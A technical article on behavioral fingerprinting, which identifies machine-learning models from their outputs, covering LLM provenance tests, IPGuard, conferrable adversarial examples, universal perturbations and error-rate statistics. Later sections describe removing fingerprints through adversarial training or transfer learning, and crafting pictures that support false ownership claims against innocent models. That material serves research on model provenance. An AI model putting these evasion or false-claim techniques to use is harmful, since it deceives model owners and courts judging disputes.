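# Behavioral Fingerprinting of AI Models

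## What behavioral fingerprinting is and how its results are judged

Behavioral fingerprinting identifies a machine-learning model from its outputs. An examiner sends the model a set of inputs, records its outputs, and compares them with those of a model whose origin is known. The examiner does not alter the model and usually does not see its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. Developers use fingerprinting to look for unlicensed copies of their models, customers use it to check that an online service runs the model it advertises, and attackers use it to find out which model an application uses before attempting an attack. Early work dealt with image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Later work covered language models and image generators.

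Suppose a company publishes a language model, and a startup then sells access to a model it claims to have built from scratch. To test that claim, the company gives both models the same random fragments of text and counts how often they continue with the same next token (a word or piece of a word). Even unrelated models will often agree, because they have learned the same language. So the company also gives the fragments to several models known to be unrelated to its own, and checks whether the startup's model agrees with the company's model more often than with these others. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) turned this comparison into a statistical test.

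The company's model here is the source model, and the startup's is the suspect model. A derivative is any model made from the source by training it further (fine-tuning), deleting some of its weights (pruning), storing its weights at lower precision (quantizing), merging its weights with another model's, or training a new model on its answers. An independent model is one made without using the source's weights or outputs. Reference models are the independent models that the examiner uses to measure ordinary agreement. The host is whoever runs the suspect model.

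A 2024 case shows the reasoning applied outside the laboratory. Researchers at Tsinghua University had scanned and annotated a collection of ancient bamboo slips and never published the data. Their model MiniCPM could read the slips, and so could Llama3-V, from a Stanford team. Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* quotes a statement by the Tsinghua professor Liu Zhiyuan that "even the error examples are the same". Two of the Stanford students apologized, according to Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024). The two projects' code was also almost identical, so behavior was only part of the evidence. Shared errors on unpublished material were still significant evidence because, unlike shared correct answers, they can't be explained by both models reading the slips correctly.

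### Four questions that look alike

An accusation that one model "is" another can mean several things, and evidence for one of them often gets used as evidence for another.

- *Is this exactly model X?* A customer who pays for a large model wants to know whether the host has quietly swapped in a cheaper one. For this purpose even a quantized copy of X is a different model.
- *Is it a derivative of X?* This is usually the licensing question. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a study of copyright auditing for language models, count a model as derived if it inherits a substantial portion of the source's learned parameters. The definition in *Stemma* (2026) covers identical models as well as derived ones, whatever settings the host runs them under.
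- *Which known model is it?* In closed-set identification the examiner picks from a fixed list, so a model that is missing from the list still receives somebody's name. Open-set identification allows the answer "none of these".
- *Did it learn from X's training data, or from X's outputs?* A yes here is compatible with completely fresh weights.

A fine-tuned copy of X is a derivative of X but not identical to it. A student model trained on X's answers may behave like X but share none of its parameters. Such a student doesn't fit neatly into Shao and colleagues' definition, although their benchmark counts it as a derivative. A model trained on a near-duplicate of X's dataset can look as if it had been trained on the dataset itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, call this last confusion independent similarity.

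Agreement between two models also cannot show whether one came from the other, whether both came from a third, or what data they had in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a public leaderboard and found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. That figure is hard to explain if the models are independent, but the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

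### Fingerprints and watermarks

A fingerprint is a trait a model already has, whereas a watermark is a signal the owner adds on purpose. Typically the owner trains the model to give an odd answer to a secret input, and later checks whether a suspect model gives the same answer.

Watermarking can make a model less accurate. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), who introduced *IPGuard*, an influential fingerprinting method for image classifiers, cite a case in which 20 watermark images lowered a classifier's test accuracy by 0.5%. By comparison, a well-known redesign of the same type of network had raised accuracy by about 1%. An owner also cannot watermark a model that is already in circulation, which rules the technique out for many disputes.

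The owner of a watermark can calculate the risk of a false alarm. If the secret answer is picked at random from a thousand possibilities, an unrelated model has about one chance in a thousand of giving it, and with a handful of such secrets the chance of a coincidental match is negligible. A fingerprint isn't picked at random, so nobody can calculate in advance how often an unrelated model will share it. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) therefore warn in *Queries, Representation & Detection* that fingerprinting offers no theoretical guarantee on false alarms and depends on strong empirical testing. Most of the difficulty in judging fingerprint results comes from the lack of such a guarantee.

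Researchers do not agree on terminology. Liu and colleagues note that the same mechanism, a trained-in response to a secret trigger, is called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies model watermarking as a type of fingerprinting. The narrower usage of "fingerprinting", which treats anything the owner inserted as a watermark instead, seems better because inserted and naturally occurring evidence fail for different reasons.

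### What the examiner can see

The examiner normally has full access to the source model but only black-box access to the suspect model, meaning they can send it inputs and read its outputs. An image classifier may return only a label, a short list of its top labels, or a probability for every class, which also shows how close the other classes were to being chosen. A language-model service may return only text, or it may also return log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to candidate tokens. These are computed from raw scores called logits.

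Methods differ in how much access to a model's output they need, and a result obtained with probabilities is weak evidence of how a method would perform on a service that returns only labels or text. Cao and colleagues use only the label. The method in *Stemma* needs logits from the source model but only text from the suspect, which is realistic because the examiner owns the source.

Text is difficult to use as evidence of a model's identity because it can change while the weights stay the same. Language models usually draw each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the host always returns the most probable token. They note that otherwise the examiner can repeat the prompt and keep the most frequent reply, though this takes more queries. Hidden instructions from the host, or documents that the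 service retrieves and adds to the prompt, also change the text.

Fingerprinting methods do much worse without access to a model's weights. On a benchmark of 149 language-model instances, Shao and colleagues measured the probability that a method rates a random derivative as more similar to the source model than a random independent model. Guessing would score 50%. Two methods that read the weights directly reached 99%, while none of the four black-box methods scored above 72%.

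### Criteria and error rates

Cao et al. and Godinot et al. set nearly the same requirements for a fingerprint. It should flag an exact copy of a model (effectiveness), still flag the copy after fine-tuning, pruning and similar changes (robustness), not flag independent models (uniqueness), and need few queries. Godinot et al. found that published classifier methods have query budgets from about 100 to 128,000. Sending many queries costs money, can disrupt the service, and makes it easier for the host to notice the testing.

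Robustness and uniqueness trade off because almost every method flags a model when its similarity score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the heavily modified derivatives but also wrongly flags more independent models. The true positive rate is the share of derivatives that a method flags, and the false positive rate is the share of independent models that it flags. Neither rate is enough to judge a method alone, since a method that flags every model has a perfect true positive rate. Researchers therefore fix the false positive rate at a tolerable level, often 5% or 1%, and report the true positive rate at that level. Godinot and colleagues justify their 5% ceiling by the serious consequences of a false accusation.

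Accuracy alone can hide how few derivatives a method detects. In the benchmark of Shao and colleagues, the four black-box methods had accuracies between 82% and 89%, but at a false positive rate of 1% they detected only 23% to 36% of the derivatives. The benchmark mixes seven model families, so most of its pairs are unrelated. By a rough count, a program that always answered "independent" would have an accuracy in the same range.

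Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false accusations if derivatives are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are derivatives, and a method with a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate is used to search for them. It would find 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 50 other models. Precision, the share of flagged models that really are derivatives, would be about 15%. The same method is far more useful for testing a single model that is already suspected because of other evidence.

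The number of models tested also limits how low a false positive rate can be shown to be. If a method wrongly flags none of 50 independent models, its true false positive rate could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence. Even that bound assumes the 50 are a representative sample of the models the method will be used on.

### One hundred queries

Suppose an examiner sends 100 queries. Independent models agree with the source on 30 of them on average, and the suspect agrees on 50. The examiner then has to work out how likely an independent model would be to agree on at least 50.

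If the suspect is independent, and each query is a separate draw with a 30% chance of a match, then the number of matches X follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of about 4.6. The chance of 50 or more matches is the upper tail:

P(X ≥ 50) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(100 − k), for k from 50 to 100, ≈ 0.000022

That is about 1 in 45,000. Under the same assumptions, an examiner who flags every suspect with 39 or more matches would have a false positive rate of 3.4%, and a threshold of 42 would lower it to 0.7%.

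The figure is the probability that an independent model would agree at least this much. It is not the probability that this suspect is independent, which also depends on how likely derivation was before the test. More importantly, the figure depends on the 30% baseline. If the right baseline for a model like the suspect is 40%, the probability rises to 2.7%, or 1 in 37. If the right baseline is 50%, the observed agreement is exactly what we would expect from an independent model.

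Baselines that high are plausible. On the leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer, and higher for more accurate models even when their developers differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A baseline taken from old or weak reference models will therefore be too low for a strong new suspect model, making it look derived from another model even if it isn't.

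Nikolić and colleagues measured how a poor choice of reference models, which they call control models, affects precision, the share of reported derivations that are real. With their full sets of controls, precision was 90% to 95%. With four controls drawn at random, it fell to 55% on a benchmark of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied one that included medical and coding models. The controls for a coding model need to include other coding models, or ordinary similarity between programs looks like copying. More queries do not solve this problem. On the varied benchmark, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of derivations found from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the more sensitive test also picked up similarities unrelated to derivation.

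The queries have to be independent too. If the 100 queries are really 20 questions, each worded five ways, and a model that matches on one wording matches on all five, then the examiner has only 10 matches out of 20, and the tail probability is 4.8%. Nikolić and colleagues draw their prompts at random and avoid fragments such as "To be or not to", which almost any model will finish the same way. The calculation is also invalid if the examiner tries several sets of queries on the suspect and reports the most damning one.

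A more cautious examiner would rank the models by how much they agree with the source instead of using the binomial. If the suspect were one more independent model from the same pool as 19 reference models, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first. That is much weaker evidence than 1 in 45,000, but probably closer to what the data support. To get a stronger result, the examiner needs more reference models that resemble the suspect in age, strength and purpose.

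### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the earlier work builds special inputs. Some are close to a classifier's decision boundary, the border in the space of possible images where its answer changes from one class to another. Two independent classifiers may label ordinary photographs the same way but have different boundaries, so inputs near the boundary can help tell them apart. Adversarial examples are a related tool. They are inputs that an optimization procedure has altered, often imperceptibly, until the model gives a wrong or chosen answer. Some fool copies of a model but not independent models. For language models, the counterpart is a prompt optimized to produce one particular reply.

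Ordinary inputs can also help identify a model, and they look less suspicious to the host. A model's responses to test images, everyday questions and random text fragments reveal its habits if the examiner carefully chooses the queries, summarizes the answers and sets the decision threshold. The examiner can use these habits to identify a language model from a list or test whether it descends from a given source. If a service reveals token probabilities, the examiner can also use evidence that is more mathematical, because a language model's last layer restricts which combinations of probabilities the model can produce, and the restriction depends on the layer's weights. Image generators leave traces in the pictures they produce.

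Other evidence, such as the bamboo slips, concerns what a model learned from. Model extraction means training a copy of a model on its answers to many queries, usually against the owner's wishes. Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The techniques overlap, and it may be impossible to tell from a student's outputs alone whether the teacher's owner gave permission.

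The host of a deployed service controls the hidden instructions, the sampling and any filters between the model and the user, and can change them to keep the model from being identified. Published tests often assume that the host is cooperative or at least uninformed. *Stemma*, for example, assumes that the host may know the general method but not the particular queries.

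## Inputs near a classifier's decision boundary

Accurate image classifiers agree on ordinary photographs largely because many photographs are either easy or too hard for all of them. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, compared 11 deliberately dissimilar classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At least ten of the 11 labeled 46.0% of the images correctly, and at least ten mislabeled another 11.5%. Only the remaining 42.5% were much use for telling the models apart. When the researchers kept only images of intermediate difficulty, the errors of many pairs of models overlapped little more than expected by chance.

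The models differ more in how they label blends of photographs than in how they label the photographs themselves. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues trained the same type of network, ResNet-18, several times from different random starting weights. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and the networks averaged about 95% accuracy on new pictures. The researchers then blended training images three at a time, in many different proportions, and compared the networks' labels for the blends. Two ResNet-18 networks agreed on about 84% of the blends, and networks of different types usually agreed less.

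These disagreements come from differences in the decision boundary. An image is on the boundary between classes i and j when the classifier's logits for the two classes are equal and no other class has a higher one. There are many boundary points to sample. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from CIFAR-10 test images and looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer, then the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on. For a normally trained network, the changes were still too small to notice after 50 directions.

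### Too close and too far

A toy example shows why a fingerprint should be near the boundary but not on it. Suppose three classifiers tell cats from dogs using two features of a picture. One is shape, u, which is −1 for a typical cat and +1 for a typical dog. The other is a faint texture, v, which is about 0 in ordinary photographs. Each classifier answers "dog" when its dog logit is higher than its cat logit, and the gaps between the two logits are:

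- Source: 5u + 50v
- Fine-tuned copy: 5u + 50v − 2
- Independent model: 5u + 10v

All three classify ordinary photographs correctly. To make a fingerprint, the owner takes a cat picture and adds texture until the source favors "dog" by a margin k. The owner also takes a dog picture and adds texture of the opposite sign until the source favors "cat" by k. (A real optimizer would also change the shape slightly.)

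| Margin k | Texture added | Copy's matches | Independent model's matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 5 | ±0.20 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 25 | ±0.60 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

With a margin of k = 1, the source's gap on the altered cat picture is +1, but the copy's is −1, so the copy still labels it "cat". The copy gives the altered dog picture the same label as the source does, because fine-tuning moved the boundary away from that picture. With k = 25, the added texture is strong enough to change even the independent model's label, so a match is no longer evidence of copying. Any margin between 2 and 20 separates the copy from the independent model perfectly.

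*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) derives general versions of these two limits. If post-processing changes each logit by at most ε, the gap between two classes shrinks by at most 2ε, so a fingerprint keeps its label on a derivative if the source's margin is greater than 2ε. For the second limit, suppose an independent model labels the original picture correctly by a margin m, and each unit of change to the picture changes the model's logits by at most L. A change of size d can close the gap by at most 2Ld, so the independent model keeps its original answer, and fails to match, as long as d < m / (2L). In the toy example, ε is 1, m is 5 and L is 5, which gives the same limits of k = 2 and k = 20.

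An owner can't measure ε, m and L for every model that might exist, so Yang and colleagues estimated them from six derivatives and six independent models. When they chose values of m and L cautious enough to cover most of the independent models, no fingerprint satisfied both conditions. With median values, 56 fingerprints did, but the limits no longer held for every model in the sample. The theory explains the trade-off well, but it doesn't provide a usable guarantee against false accusations.

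The trade-off is less severe near a point where many boundaries meet. In *IrisFP*, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) build images for which the source model gives one class a modest lead and all the others nearly equal probabilities. With ten classes, for example, the leading class might have a probability of 30% and the others about 8% each. Near a single boundary, the leading class might also have 30% but the second class 29%, so a much smaller shift would change the answer.

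### How IPGuard makes a fingerprint

IPGuard, which Cao and colleagues first posted in 2019, leaves the choice of margin to experiment. The owner makes each fingerprint picture as follows.

1. Choose a starting picture, which can be either a training image or random pixels. The source's label for it is class i.
2. Choose a second class, j, either at random or by taking the class that the source considers least likely for that picture.
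3. Alter the picture x by gradient descent to minimize the objective below.
4. Stop when the objective reaches zero, or after 1,000 steps, and record the picture with the source's label for it.

The objective is:

ReLU(Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k) + ReLU(max Zₜ(x) − Zᵢ(x)), with the maximum taken over all classes t other than i and j

Here Zᵢ(x) is the source's logit for class i, and ReLU(s) is s if s is positive and zero otherwise. The first term reaches zero once class j's logit exceeds class i's by at least k. The second reaches zero once no third class has a higher logit than class i. When both are zero, the source ranks j first and i second, so the picture is just across the border between those two classes.

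The margin k is measured in logits. A lead of k makes class j's probability eᵏ times class i's. Even k = 5 gives a ratio of about 148 to 1, so a picture "near" the boundary can still get a confident answer. A picture's distance from the boundary in pixels also depends on how steeply the logits change around it, so the same k puts some fingerprints much farther from the boundary than others.

IPGuard is fast because it doesn't limit how much it changes a picture. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard way to make adversarial examples, searches for the smallest change that will fool a classifier, because an attacker doesn't want people to notice it, but changes made for a fingerprint can be noticeable. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, IPGuard's changes were about twice as large as the attack's, but it found its pictures more than 100 times faster. On ImageNet, it took about 76 seconds per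 picture, compared with about 20 minutes for the attack.

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the fingerprint pictures and compares its labels with the recorded ones. If the share that match, called the matching rate, reaches a threshold, the owner flags the model. Cao and colleagues used 100 pictures and found that using 10,000 gave almost no improvement.

### Results on three image collections

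Cao and colleagues made derivatives of three source models in six ways. They fine-tuned either the last layer or the whole network. They also replaced the last layer with random weights and then retrained either that layer or the whole network. Finally, they pruned either individual weights or whole filters (the pattern detectors in an image network) and then retrained the model. They increased the pruning until accuracy had dropped by over three percentage points.

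For each CIFAR collection, the independent models were 50 networks of the same type as the source, 20 networks of other types and 10 random forests, a much simpler kind of classifier. For ImageNet, they were 10 publicly available networks, none of the same type as the source.

The researchers wanted a measure that rewards a wide gap between derivatives and independent models. The usual measure, known as AUC, is the one Shao and colleagues used: how often a random derivative outranks a random independent model. It is perfect as soon as every derivative ranks above every independent model, even if the gap is a single percentage point. They therefore defined the area under the robustness-uniqueness curves:

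ARUC = ∫ min{R(τ), U(τ)} dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

R(τ) is the share of derivatives flagged at threshold τ, and U(τ) is the share of independent models not flagged. A score near 1 means almost any threshold would work.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives / independent models | 15 / 80 | 14 / 80 | 10 / 10 |
| Lowest matching rate of a derivative | 71% | 99% | 90% |
| Highest matching rate of an independent model | 9% | 2% | 1% |
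| ARUC, IPGuard | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| ARUC, Carlini-Wagner | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Seconds per picture, IPGuard | 0.4 | 2.5 | 76 |
| Seconds per picture, Carlini-Wagner | 200 | 306 | 1,220 |

IPGuard separated the two groups completely on all three collections. Two faster ways of making adversarial examples, which don't control the distance from the boundary, scored between 0.43 and 0.65. Removing filters moved the boundary most. The 71% on CIFAR-10 came from a network with seven-sixteenths of the filters removed from most of its layers. Its accuracy had fallen only from 91% to 88%.

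The effect of k followed the pattern in the toy example. As k increased, both the derivatives and the independent models matched more often. The derivatives' rates rose faster at first and the independent models' rose faster later, so ARUC rose and then fell. On ImageNet, ARUC had not begun to fall at k = 200. When k was large, choosing the least likely class as j worked better than choosing at random, perhaps because the boundary with an unlikely class varies more between models.

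These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best k for each collection using the same suspect models they scored. A real owner would have to choose k and the threshold using other models. The ImageNet result also depends on only ten independent models, which is too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). None of the ten was of the same type as the source model.

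### Heavier fine-tuning and copies trained afresh

Later tests of IPGuard, including one from the laboratory that developed it, found much weaker results. In *IPCert*, Jiang, Fang and Gong (2023) trained source models on half of each dataset's training data and fine-tuned them on the other half. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned copy matched 65% of the fingerprints, compared with a maximum of 14% among 50 independent models. On CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned copy matched only 3%, the same as the maximum among the independent models.

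Cao and colleagues had reported 100% for fine-tuned copies on both collections, but they had fine-tuned on the source's own training data and chosen the best settings for each collection. Jiang and colleagues used new data, a fixed k of 5, and random starting pictures and class pairs. Their experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered most. The newer test is closer to a real dispute, though, because someone who takes a model usually fine-tunes it on their own data.

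Yang and colleagues tested IPGuard on CIFAR-10 against 120 independent models. Its AUC was 99.9% for pruned copies, 74% for fine-tuned ones, and 62% after adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples so that they no longer fool it). The last drop is expected from Paiton and colleagues' finding that adversarial training flattens decision boundaries and moves them farther from the images.

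The type of network also matters. In tests by Geng and colleagues, IPGuard's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 68% when the source model was a ResNet-18 and 82% when it was a MobileNet-V2, a smaller network. The same four people wrote both of these 2026 papers and were promoting their own methods, so the two sets of results don't independently confirm each other.

Cao and colleagues did not test model extraction, citing limited resources, and they suggested that distillation might defeat their method. Fine-tuning and pruning start from the source's weights and usually leave much of its boundary in place, but a copy trained from scratch learns only from the source's answers to a set of pictures. In the toy example, if those pictures are ordinary photographs with almost no texture, the answers contain almost no information about the 50v term. The copy could learn 5u + 10v instead and reproduce every answer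 without matching any fingerprint made with k = 5.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that an adversarial example captures only the local shape of the boundary, which may change during extraction. Yang and colleagues' results support this. When they distilled the source model into a new network, IPGuard's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 56%. It flagged 58% of the distilled copies, but also 46% of the independent models.

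Somepalli and colleagues compared how networks divide the space between training images, and found that distilled students almost always matched their teachers more closely than normally trained networks of the same type did. But they measured agreement across whole planes of blended images, most of which are not especially close to a boundary. A student can therefore share the rough layout of its teacher's regions but have different boundaries where IPGuard places its fingerprints. Detecting such students requires inputs whose labels survive retraining, and later researchers searched directly for these inputs, which they called "conferrable examples".

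## Adversarial examples that carry over only to copies

An adversarial example made for one classifier sometimes fools others too, a property called transferability. An image used as a fingerprint must transfer to copies of the source model, including those trained from scratch on its answers, but not to independent models.

Adversarial examples transfer much better between some models than others. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, tested transfer among 48 ImageNet classifiers. They made adversarial examples with one classifier and measured how much they had to change each picture before it fooled another. For one target, examples from a randomly chosen classifier did worse almost half the time than an attack that used no other model and queried the target 2,000 times. Examples usually transferred better between networks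 of similar design, but some transferred very well between quite different designs, so two models can share a weakness without either being a copy of the other.

### How to find conferrable examples

In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019), Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum looked for adversarial examples that transfer to copies extracted from the source model but not to independently trained models. They called these examples conferrable. An extracted copy learns to reproduce the source's labels, including the wrong ones, whereas an independent model learns from the true labels. The copy may therefore pick up weaknesses that the independent model doesn't have.

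For a picture x that the source wrongly labels t, the score is:

Confer(S, R, x; t) = Transfer(S, x; t) × (1 − Transfer(R, x; t))

Here S is a set of extracted copies, R is a set of reference models, and Transfer is the share of models in a set that label the picture t. If 90% of the copies and 20% of the reference models label it t, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The score is zero if every model labels the picture t or if no copy does.

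The owner can't calculate this score for all possible models, so Lukas and colleagues estimate it from models that the owner trains:

1. Train 18 copies on the source's labels for a set of pictures, and 18 reference models on the true labels.
2. Average the copies' probabilities for each class, and do the same for the reference models. Combine the averages into a smooth version of the score, because the real score changes in jumps and gradient descent can't follow it.
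3. Alter an ordinary picture to raise the smooth score for some class, without changing any pixel by more than a limit ε. At the same time, push the source's answer away from its original one and keep the copies' answers close to the source's.
4. Calculate the real score on the 36 models, and keep the picture if the score is at least 0.95.
5. Record the source's label for each picture that remains.

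A picture passes the fourth step only if all the copies give the source's label and none of the reference models does. With 18 models in each set, a single exception lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944, which is too low to pass.

The owner then tests a suspect model as with IPGuard, and sets the threshold by measuring the matching rates of known copies and reference models.

### Conferrable examples on new models

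Lukas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 examples separated copies from reference models much less cleanly when tested on five new models of each kind. With ε = 0.01, the copies matched on 85% of the examples and the reference models on 42%, a score of 0.49. With ε = 0.15, the rates were 98% and 75%, and the score fell to 0.24. Larger changes make an example more robust but less unique, as a larger margin does for IPGuard. The scores had been nearly perfect on the models used to make the examples, so the optimization had partly fitted the peculiarities of those models. Using more models to make the examples would probably help.

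A matching rate of 42% is high for a task with ten classes. One reason is that the examples often lead a model to label a picture as a similar class, such as a cat as a dog. An independent model that misclassifies a cat picture is likely to call it a dog too. Lukas and colleagues also found that models trained on the same dataset tend to share weaknesses.

Even so, the matching rates of copies and reference models differed enough to tell them apart. For ε = 0.025, the researchers set the threshold at a matching rate of 75%. In a test on ten unseen retrained copies and reference models, the AUC was 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard. The copies matched 17.6% of IPGuard's pictures and the reference models 16.3%, so IPGuard's matching rates provided almost no information for distinguishing them. However, ten models are too few to establish a low false positive rate.

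Lukas and colleagues then tried many ways of removing the fingerprint. They counted an attempt as successful only if the copy's matching rate fell below the threshold and its accuracy was at least 85.55%, compared with the source's 89.3%.

| How the attacker made the copy | Copy's accuracy | Still detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned the source | 87.3–89.6% | Yes |
| Pruned 70% or 80% of the weights | 87.0–88.0% | Yes |
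| Trained a new network on the source's labels for CIFAR-10 | 89.2–90.9% | Yes |
| Did the same with CINIC, a similar collection | 87.1% | Yes |
| Used one of three published extraction methods | 84.6–88.7% | Yes |
| Used true labels for half of the pictures | 89.5% | Yes |
| Transfer learning with CINIC | 88.2% | Yes |
| Transfer learning with CIFAR-10 | 89.6% | No |
| Adversarial training from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | No |

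Transfer learning here means starting with a network trained on a shrunken version of ImageNet and retraining it on the source's labels. With CIFAR-10 pictures, this network passed 80% accuracy after one pass through the data. Lukas and colleagues suggest that it then changed too little to pick up the source's weaknesses. The attack failed with CINIC pictures. Other results also suggest that detection is easier when the attacker's data differ from the owner's. Compared with CIFAR-10, CINIC produced copies that matched more often and independent models that matched less often.

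Adversarial training weakened the fingerprint most. Copies trained this way matched only 15% of the pictures at ε = 0.025, well below the rate for ordinary independent models, and they lost no accuracy. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the owner could include adversarially trained models when making the fingerprint, but they did not test this.

In the attack with true labels, the copy matched less often the more true labels the attacker had. A model trained on 80% true labels and 20% labels from the source is mostly independent, and fingerprinting can't determine how much copying should count as theft.

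The method also worked on 100 classes from the shrunken ImageNet. Copies matched on 76% to 100% of the pictures, while five reference models matched on 34% to 61%. The most accurate reference model had the highest rate of the five. This is only one case, but it fits the broader pattern that strong independent models agree more.

The biggest practical obstacle is training dozens of models, which is cheap for CIFAR-10 but not for a model that cost millions of dollars. Later methods still select pictures using two sets of models. Geng and colleagues, for example, group slightly different pictures and keep the groups that best separate known derivatives from independent models. They measure separation as the difference between the two sets' average matching rates, relative to how much the rates vary within each set. Each group also gets its own threshold, which is the same number of standard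 deviations from both averages. If derivatives match at 90% ± 5% and independent models at 40% ± 20%, the threshold is 80%, two standard deviations from each average.

All of these methods assume that the suspect model still outputs the source model's classes. *UniReFP* (2026) points out that if someone turns a stolen classifier into a model that locates or outlines objects, its outputs take a different form and the examiner has no labels to compare.

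### Universal perturbations

Conferrable examples still probe the boundary one point at a time. Peng and colleagues instead use a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that changes a model's answers when added to almost any picture. Formally, a pattern v is universal for a model f if

P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ

where f(x) is the predicted class of a random picture x, δ is the share of pictures on which the pattern may fail, and ξ limits its size. In their experiments, the pattern changed the answer for over 80% of pictures.

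Such a pattern can exist because the boundary has similar orientations in many places. Near any picture, a small change crosses the boundary most quickly in a particular direction. If these directions were unrelated from one picture to the next, no single pattern would work on most pictures. Universal perturbations lie in a small set of directions that includes most of these local directions, so they reflect the boundary's overall shape.

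Peng and colleagues tested whether extraction preserves this overall shape. They first found pictures exactly on the source's boundary and gave them to extracted copies. The copies usually classified these pictures with high confidence, so the boundary had moved away from those points. They then calculated universal perturbations for each model and compared their main directions with the source's. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, the differences were about a third as large for extracted copies as for independent models.

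Calculating a universal perturbation requires the model's weights, which the owner doesn't have for the suspect, so the owner calculates a perturbation for the source and checks whether it also works on the suspect. A fingerprint consists of the suspect's outputs for 100 pictures, each with and without the perturbation. The owner sorts the training pictures into 100 clusters according to how the source represents them and takes one picture from each to cover many parts of the boundary.

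To decide whether two lists of outputs are similar, Peng and colleagues train an encoder, a small network that turns each list into a vector, and measure the cosine of the angle between the source's vector and the suspect's. A cosine near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction. They train the encoder on five extracted copies and five independent models using contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of the source and its copies together and pushes those of the independent models away. The owner still has to train ten models, but this is far fewer than Lukas and colleagues used.

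On CIFAR-10, the average similarity to the source was about 0.99 for extracted copies and between 0.05 and 0.30 for independent models, depending on the type of network. On Tiny ImageNet, where the extracted copies were less accurate, the ranges were 0.73 to 0.82 for copies and 0.24 to 0.29 for independent models. The AUC was 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.83, 0.75 and 0.61 for IPGuard. Independent models whose training data overlapped with the source's by up to 90% did not look more like copies.

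Peng and colleagues report over 99.99% confidence from 20 fingerprints. Each fingerprint needs 200 queries, so the total is 4,000, compared with 100 for IPGuard. The confidence comes from a t-test of whether the suspect's average similarity is higher than that of the independent models. This is easier to show than copying, because some innocent models will be slightly more similar to the source than the average innocent model, and with enough fingerprints the test would flag them too. In the published experiments, the gap between copies and independent models was wide enough that this didn't matter, but it could matter for a borderline suspect.

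The fingerprint was robust to fine-tuning, quantization and pruning of up to 60% of the weights on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training eventually hid an extracted copy, but only after lowering its accuracy by 17 percentage points. This is consistent with the result of Lukas and colleagues, whose attacker used adversarial training from the start on a different dataset. It is unclear whether universal perturbations would detect a copy made that way.

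### False claims of ownership

The discussion so far has assumed an honest accuser. Peng and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to start a baseless lawsuit, and they recommend that a trusted third party check the claim and look for other evidence. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily a dishonest accuser can produce evidence for a false claim.

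They assume a procedure in which an accuser registers a model and its fingerprint and receives a timestamp. In a later dispute, a judge confirms that the registration came first, sends the fingerprint's pictures to both models, and checks whether the suspect gives enough of the registered wrong labels. The timestamp prevents the accuser from designing the pictures after seeing the suspect's model.

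A dishonest accuser doesn't need to see the suspect model, only to have training data similar to the suspect's. The accuser can train several independent models and look for pictures that fool all of them, whereas an honest owner of conferrable examples looks for pictures that do not fool independent models. The accuser's pictures will probably fool the next independent model as well, and the accuser can then present that model as a copy.

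Liu and colleagues tested this on several watermarking and fingerprinting methods, using 100 pictures for each. The results for conferrable examples are below, at two thresholds. The first is the average matching rate of honest copies and independent models, which they consider the most sensible choice. The second is the lowest matching rate of any copy, which makes false claims hardest.

| Innocent model | Average threshold | Strictest threshold | Matching rate after the attack |
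|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | 57.5% | 87% | 94–99% |
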